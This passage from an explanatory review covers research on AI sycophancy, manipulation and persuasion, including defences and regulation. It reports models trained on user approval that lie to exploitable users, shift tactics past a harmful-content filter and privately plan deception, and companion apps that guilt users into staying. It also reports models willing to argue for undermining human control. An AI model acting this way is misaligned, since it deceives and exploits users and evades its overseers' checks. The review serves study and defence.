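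This also makes the behaviour hard to detect. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the difference disappeared. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot no longer learned to lie about the booking and instead learned to raise doubts about whether the user should travel, which the filter was less likely to catch.

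As with the simulated recommenders, the researchers decided how users would respond, so these experiments can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users and that their setup for advice on harmful choices was unrealistic. But they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

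### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside a simulation came six months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By the company's own account, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

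The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. Its explanation doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

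User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

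This is stronger evidence than a simulation would be that training on approval can make a real product more sycophantic. It is not evidence of the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because OpenAI describes a general change in the model's behaviour. However, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy. A chatbot would need that kind of information to learn which users it could exploit.

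### How flattery affects a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy was. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

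Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested whether this matters. In the first two, people imagined being in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7, after the sycophantic version than after the other version.

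| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people knew the real story, but remained. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after a critical reply and in 50% after a sycophantic one. Neither a warm tone nor the label giving the reply's source measurably changed how people judged the quarrel, although they trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI.

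People rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to ask the same source again. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Such reactions would lead training on approval to produce more sycophancy. Williams and colleagues had only been able to assume that people react this way.

It is less clear what caused the difference, because the experiments had no neutral condition. The live-chat result would look the same if flattery left people as certain as before and criticism made them a point less certain. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. They also measured intentions right after the conversation, so some people who refused to apologise may have apologised the following week.

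*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does include a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The sycophantic AI affected how people experienced contact with other humans, which is a different outcome from certainty about a quarrel, so the paper doesn't fill the gap in the earlier experiments. But it suggests that flattery does another kind of harm, since friends who sometimes disagree may start to seem like hard work.

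### When flattery doesn't change opinions

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker role for sycophancy in political conversations. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told the AI to maintain one of the two positions or gave it no position, but never told it to persuade anyone.

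Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI was assigned that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite view. When it was assigned no position, people still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Another language model classified the AI as sycophantic in 87–98% of conversations, depending on the condition. A conversation counted as sycophantic if the AI reinforced the user's opinion or softened its objections until they were no longer a real challenge. People enjoyed sycophantic conversations more and thought the AI agreed with them more, but sycophancy was not associated with opinion change.

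The null result is weaker than it sounds. Nearly every conversation was sycophantic, which left only about 40 others for comparison, judging by the percentages. The estimated effect was −0.05 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the one the AI had when it argued for "too far". The researchers also point out that they didn't assign sycophancy at random.

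By contrast, Rathje and colleagues reported in a 2025 paper, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), that sycophantic AI makes attitudes more extreme and people more overconfident. The subject of the conversation may also matter. Someone who asks whether they were wrong to shout at their sister wants a verdict, and a flattering chatbot gives them a favorable one. In the voice experiment, the AI could compliment people on their insight while arguing for a position they disagreed with. The compliments may have made the argument more pleasant but no more convincing.

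### Companion chatbots and dependence

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and their makers have an interest in long conversations. Short-term chatbot use can reduce loneliness, according to earlier work cited in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). But some users of the companion app Replika become emotionally dependent on it, often because they feel the chatbot has needs they must attend to.

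The same paper reports a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT, with 981 participants. The researchers varied whether people used text or voice and what kind of conversation they had. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less.

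The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation, but participants chose how much to chat. The correlation between use and loneliness therefore doesn't establish that chatbots make people lonely. A woman whose friends have moved away, for example, may talk to a chatbot more because she is already lonely.

Some companion apps also try to keep people from leaving. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues have studied apps that respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or curious. An app might say that it will be lonely, or that it was just about to reveal a secret. A user who stays another five minutes out of guilt hasn't been given a reason to stay, which fits the definition of manipulation used here. But we can't tell from the behaviour alone where the tactic came from. A model could have learned it from users' reactions, copied it from fiction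 in its training text, or followed instructions from a developer who wanted longer sessions. Only the first would fit the optimisation view.

### Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations

All these experiments create a situation and measure the results. Sharma, McCain and colleagues' *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations, discard those that were clearly irrelevant, and rate the rest from "none" to "severe".

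The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could compromise someone's judgement. The AI might distort the person's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message they send to a girlfriend. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in this sample. Severe potential for the other two was rarer, but still found in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

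Those figures describe a risk of harm, but the researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. Some users complained that a message they had sent "wasn't me".

Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who uses a chatbot mainly to discuss their marriage.

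The AI seldom invented false information in these conversations. More often, it validated what the user already believed, and most users sought this validation. This behavior by the AI is closer to the sycophancy in Cheng and colleagues' experiments than to deliberately promoting a falsehood.

#### What the classifier can and can't establish

The rates are uncertain because rare events are hard to count with an imperfect classifier. If the models wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as "severe", that would add 750 false cases, compared with about 1,140 reported. In tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The initial screening also discarded slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept, and nobody could count users who regretted a decision but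 never came back to mention it.

Sharma and colleagues say their results shouldn't be read as precise rates. They looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person over time. Users of other chatbots may also differ from the users they studied.

#### Whether users approve

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, presumably because those people didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were below average where people had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, since they often regretted it. Developers can therefore use ratings to find harm that users notice, but training on ratings may reinforce harm that users miss.

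Sharma and colleagues tested whether training passes these preferences on to the chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into compromising someone's judgement, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. Picking from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was harmful. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It apparently didn't favour harmful replies as much as users did, but it didn't protect against them either.

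Risky conversations made up a growing share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers don't attribute it to any one cause.

### Reported delusions

The most serious claim about sycophantic chatbots is that they can drive people into delusion. In June 2025, the *New York Times* reported on people who "spiralled" after asking a chatbot questions, and in August CNN reported on a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. A transcript can show what a chatbot wrote, but a lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and the court has to decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

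Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't depend on journalists or lawyers. In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In another, it confirmed that users were prophets or gods. One summary describes about 50 cases in which people came to believe conspiracy theories or similar claims. Some of these people ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. A language model wrote the summaries these descriptions come from, and the researchers found that they were not always faithful to the conversations. Nobody examined the users.

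Chatbots sometimes reinforce beliefs that look delusional, but nobody knows how often. The "severe" rating behind the 0.076% figure also covers conversations in which the AI simply made something up, so the figure is not a rate of delusion. It also counts conversations rather than people, and one very unwell person could account for dozens of them.

Establishing whether chatbots cause delusions is harder still. Sharma and colleagues note that ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users. If one in 10,000 of them became delusional each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 80,000 people, and many would have talked to ChatGPT about their new beliefs. Their transcripts could look as alarming as those of people whom a chatbot had made ill.

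Someone who suspects that his neighbours are spying on him may already be unwell, but a chatbot that calls his suspicion "100% certain" could still make him worse or delay his getting help. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare similar people whose chatbots responded differently. Companies already create such groups when they test a new version on randomly chosen users. OpenAI's test of the April update recorded whether people liked the model and how they used it. In a similar test, a company could also ask users how they were doing a month later.

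### Whether the chatbot has an aim

None of these effects requires the chatbot to want anything. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model only had to learn that certain replies to certain users would earn a thumbs-up. It learned to lie about bookings when trained without a filter, and to discourage travel in a separate round of training with one. Each round produced whatever its ratings rewarded, so the difference in tactics is not evidence that the model changed its plan when the first one was blocked.

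Some of their other results are more suggestive. The researchers let one trained model reason privately before replying, and compared its reasoning when the same user had different character traits. It often planned to manipulate or deceive exploitable users, and almost always justified this as being for their own good. In rare cases it wrote down openly harmful motives. The harmful behavior also often spread to kinds of conversation not included in the training.

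If the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its replies, it is evidence of something like intent. But earlier research has found that such reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its replies, and Williams and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to produce excuses for what it was going to do anyway. They draw no firm conclusion. In DeepMind's experiments, Gemini sometimes manipulated people without being told to, but the researchers had given it a goal, so these experiments don't settle the question either.

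A better test would be to train a chatbot to keep lonely users talking, then put it in a setting where flattery no longer works but some other method, such as hiding the option to end the chat, would. If the chatbot tried the new method without further training, that would be some evidence that it aims to keep users talking. If it merely continued to flatter them, it would probably have learned only a habit of flattery.

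## Whether people and institutions can resist

The limited-persuasion view is that people will learn to discount persuasive AI much as they learned to discount advertising, while the strong-persuasion view is that a capable enough system would find a way round whatever they learned. Researchers can only test current defences against current chatbots, but in those tests some defences did nothing and others halved the persuasive effect.

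### Labels and disclosures

The simplest defence is to label AI-written material. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it changed the effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0).

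Other studies have found that people respond less favourably to arguments attributed to AI. In one, described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But people can judge an argument weak and still shift their opinion towards its conclusion.

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in conversations between 1,500 UK adults and a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign.

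| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% of people knew they had talked to an AI. They didn't know that it had been instructed to argue for one side and to conceal this.

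Even the reduced shift of 6.3 points is about what professional canvassers achieved in the British experiments with human persuaders. The comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed, but it suggests that an AI may move a forewarned person about as far as a skilled human moves an unsuspecting one. The chatbot also couldn't adapt, because its software had no record of who had seen the disclosure. A more capable persuader might notice a listener's suspicion and respond to it.

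Disclosing the aim counters hidden persuasion only if whoever runs the chatbot is honest, and campaigns have a reason to be dishonest. Participants who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

### General warnings

A general warning doesn't depend on the campaign's honesty. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that tried to change their views. Some first read a few sentences warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

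Across two experiments, such warnings cut the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). This reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the AI hadn't moved people very far on some of the topics. Also telling some participants which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

People who learned to ignore everything an AI wrote would lose good information as well as bad. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in generative AI, which is mildly reassuring. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) provide better evidence in *Just the Facts*. They told some believers in a conspiracy theory that an AI would try to change their minds, and the AI still reduced their belief about as much as it did for people who hadn't been told. The experiment was large enough to detect a halving of the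 effect, but not a smaller reduction.

Warnings may therefore make one-sided political arguments less persuasive while having little effect on how persuasive strong factual evidence is. That would be an ideal defence, but the two sets of experiments differ in subject, wording and AI model. A proper test would give the same warning to people who then hear either true or false claims about the same subject.

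Warnings can reduce the effect of open argument and of a chatbot with a hidden aim, at least during one conversation, but they failed to protect people using a biased writing assistant. They may also work less well once people have seen them many times.

### Inoculation and live alerts

Inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of a manipulative tactic so they can resist it later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a 2010 meta-analysis found that the resistance extends to arguments the training didn't cover. Inoculation is also easy to deliver widely. In one field experiment, researchers placed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques in YouTube's ad slots and reached about 5.4 million users.

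*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved people's discernment without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies with 7,286 people. Training against emotional manipulation helped participants recognise it, but they became no better at telling true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

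Most of this research used posts and other fixed content, but a chatbot mixes manipulation with real help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with an AI that sometimes steered them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. The table shows how often people followed the steered recommendations.

| Help against manipulation | Recommendations followed |
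|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Alert from a separate AI when it detected a tactic | 53.7% |
| The same alert, with a required written response | 63.0% |

Only the simple alert made a statistically significant difference. Briefing people about the tactics in advance, the form closest to inoculation, did not, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

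Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. Those who received alerts were not significantly more aware of the manipulation tactics afterwards. Flattery was especially hard to spot. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a larger test of live alerts, in which 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, the interface highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic and explained what aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than those of people without this help. The designers had dropped a side panel that listed every tactic so far, because people who tried an early version found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

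Live alerts seem to be the most promising defence against hidden persuasion. However, the researchers had written the AI's hidden aim themselves, while a monitor on someone's phone would have to infer it. A monitor that raised false alarms could also steer people away from good advice. Neither experiment followed people who had become attached to a companion chatbot, and someone who regards the chatbot as their closest friend may turn the monitor off.

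### Learning which adviser to trust

If people are as vigilant as Mercier argues, they might not need alerts, because they would learn from experience which AI to believe. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with hard two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants answered the questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

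When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, people did not learn to distrust the unreliable AI, even after four conversations in which it was always wrong. They later followed it 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

The AI was also no better at arguing for true answers than for false ones, except with people who were very confident at the start. Some participants were psychology students answering deliberately difficult puzzles, so people may do better on subjects they know.

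Experience therefore protects people when they soon find out whether the advice was good. Someone who misses a train because of a chatbot will trust it less about trains. But a voter may never find out whether a chatbot was right about the effects of a tax. An AI could gain people's trust by giving accurate train times and then use that trust to mislead them about taxes, which is the danger Barnes described.

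### Whether an opposing AI cancels a persuasive one

A second AI could do the checking that people can't. Burtell and Woodside suggest training one to spot false or deceptive language and notify the user. In another proposal, known as debate, two equally capable AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

The argument for having AIs debate each other is that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Suppose a chatbot makes 22 claims in favour of a hospital merger and seven are wrong. An opposing AI can pick the worst error and say where to find the correct figure. The listener then has to check only that figure, however clever the original argument was.

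The case against debate between AIs is that the listener still has to decide who is right about a disputed figure. The dishonest AI can say that its opponent's source is out of date, and the opponent can dispute that. Hearing them argue for longer doesn't give the listener the expertise to judge. Some arguments are also so long and complicated that even an honest expert can't find the mistake. And if listeners share a bias, the dishonest side can appeal to it.

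Two experiments compared AI debate with advice from a single AI that argued for one assigned answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, and its judges included both people with mainstream views and sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides of the debate.

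| Subject and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific developments, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific developments, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments and a single adviser didn't. In the second experiment, debate raised judges' accuracy by 16 points, from 41% to about 57%. Judges had to choose between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time, and accuracy would have risen by about nine points if everyone had simply guessed again. The percentages suggest that there were about 92 judges in this group, which would give the final figure a margin of error of about ten points either way, so we can't be confident that these judges ended up better than chance. The COVID-19 judges gained less but finished clearly above chance.

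Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. Weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for humans. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar people, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one, though this reversed when the panels were diverse.

Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models didn't reliably help. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models were much more accurate than the human judges to begin with, so an AI might still be a useful adviser on such questions even where debate doesn't help.

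These results give modest support to the idea that truth has an advantage in open debate. But the debates were between equally matched AIs, and each judge had to read both sides. On political questions without a correct answer, two opposing AIs might just cancel out each other's influence, but not if people consulted only the one they already liked. And an opposing AI can't answer a persuader that nobody has noticed.

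### Which models agree to argue for harmful conclusions

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful persuasion requests. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests this with 600 statements that range from harmless opinions to calls for serious crimes. Researchers tell a model to persuade a simulated user of a statement, and another model judges whether the first model tried. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, and *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on newer models.

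| Model | How often it argued for clearly harmful conclusions |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | around 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | below 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | below 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | almost always |

Claude had improved by early 2026, while Gemini had become much worse. Gemini's rate was about 90% when it was set to do little reasoning before replying and about 25% when it was set to do a lot.

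Models that refuse to argue for crimes may still argue for falsehoods. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to undermine human control. In Costello and colleagues' later experiment on conspiracy beliefs, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction to promote a theory in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94%, Gemini 3 Pro in 88% and GPT-5.2 in 21%.

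The rates measure how often models will try to persuade, not how often they succeed, and they apply only while a model's safeguards are in place. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, and it then almost never refused. Burtell and Woodside add that anyone who obtains a model's files can copy it without limit, and small open models can already be trained to persuade about as well as large commercial ones. Refusals therefore limit what a casual user can do with a mainstream chatbot, but do much less to stop a government or a well-funded campaign. They also don't prevent flattery, since a chatbot can flatter users who haven't asked for anything harmful.

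### What companies count as a severe risk

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made opposite decisions about whether to count persuasion among the most serious risks of AI. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that require extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be likely to result. The company said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

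Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models did, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimates were very imprecise. On one measure, the odds of changing someone's mind were more than double those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If tests are too small to show when a model has crossed a threshold for manipulation, the threshold isn't useful.

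OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track. The April 2025 version dropped it and kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

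By that definition, a chatbot that swung a national election might not count. The definition also excludes small effects on many people, such as those of the flattery OpenAI released the same month. Google's threshold would probably exclude them too, because it concerns deliberate misuse that causes severe harm.

### What the law forbids

Burtell and Woodside argue that a complete ban on persuasive AI would be unworkable because nearly anything can persuade someone. The European Union's AI Act instead bans two practices, and both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that violate them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

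| | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploiting vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Its objective or effect | Materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts behaviour |
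| Decision required | One the person would not otherwise have taken | None specified |
| Harm required | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, someone else or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or someone else |

A company can't always escape liability by showing that it meant no harm, because the effect can be enough. But the word "purposefully" leaves room for dispute about a system that learned a manipulative technique from users' clicks.

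The harm requirement narrows both bans considerably. The first ban would probably apply to a chatbot that lied to a pensioner until she moved her savings into a worthless fund, but probably not to one that used a selection of true facts to persuade her to change her vote. The second ban doesn't mention loneliness, so a lonely but otherwise secure adult might not count as vulnerable.

Article 50 of the same Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that this disclosure made no difference in their experiment. They suggest borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which doesn't cover chatbots but requires advertisements to name their sponsor and explain any targeting that uses personal data.

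Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. Users have to choose this version themselves, and it may have little effect on their opinions, since switching off X's algorithm didn't reverse the shift that switching it on had produced. A ranking by overall popularity would also satisfy the rule, but such rankings can still favour extreme content. The evidence for feeds that move hostile posts down is slightly better, but Article 38 doesn't require them.

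The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. It doesn't evaluate "puffery", such as calling something the best product ever, presumably because customers recognise an advertiser's boast. Burtell and Woodside note that people might take the same words much more seriously from a personal assistant they trust.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, deal more directly with emotional dependence. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It would also have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it is less likely to help someone who keeps talking because she has nobody else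 to talk to.
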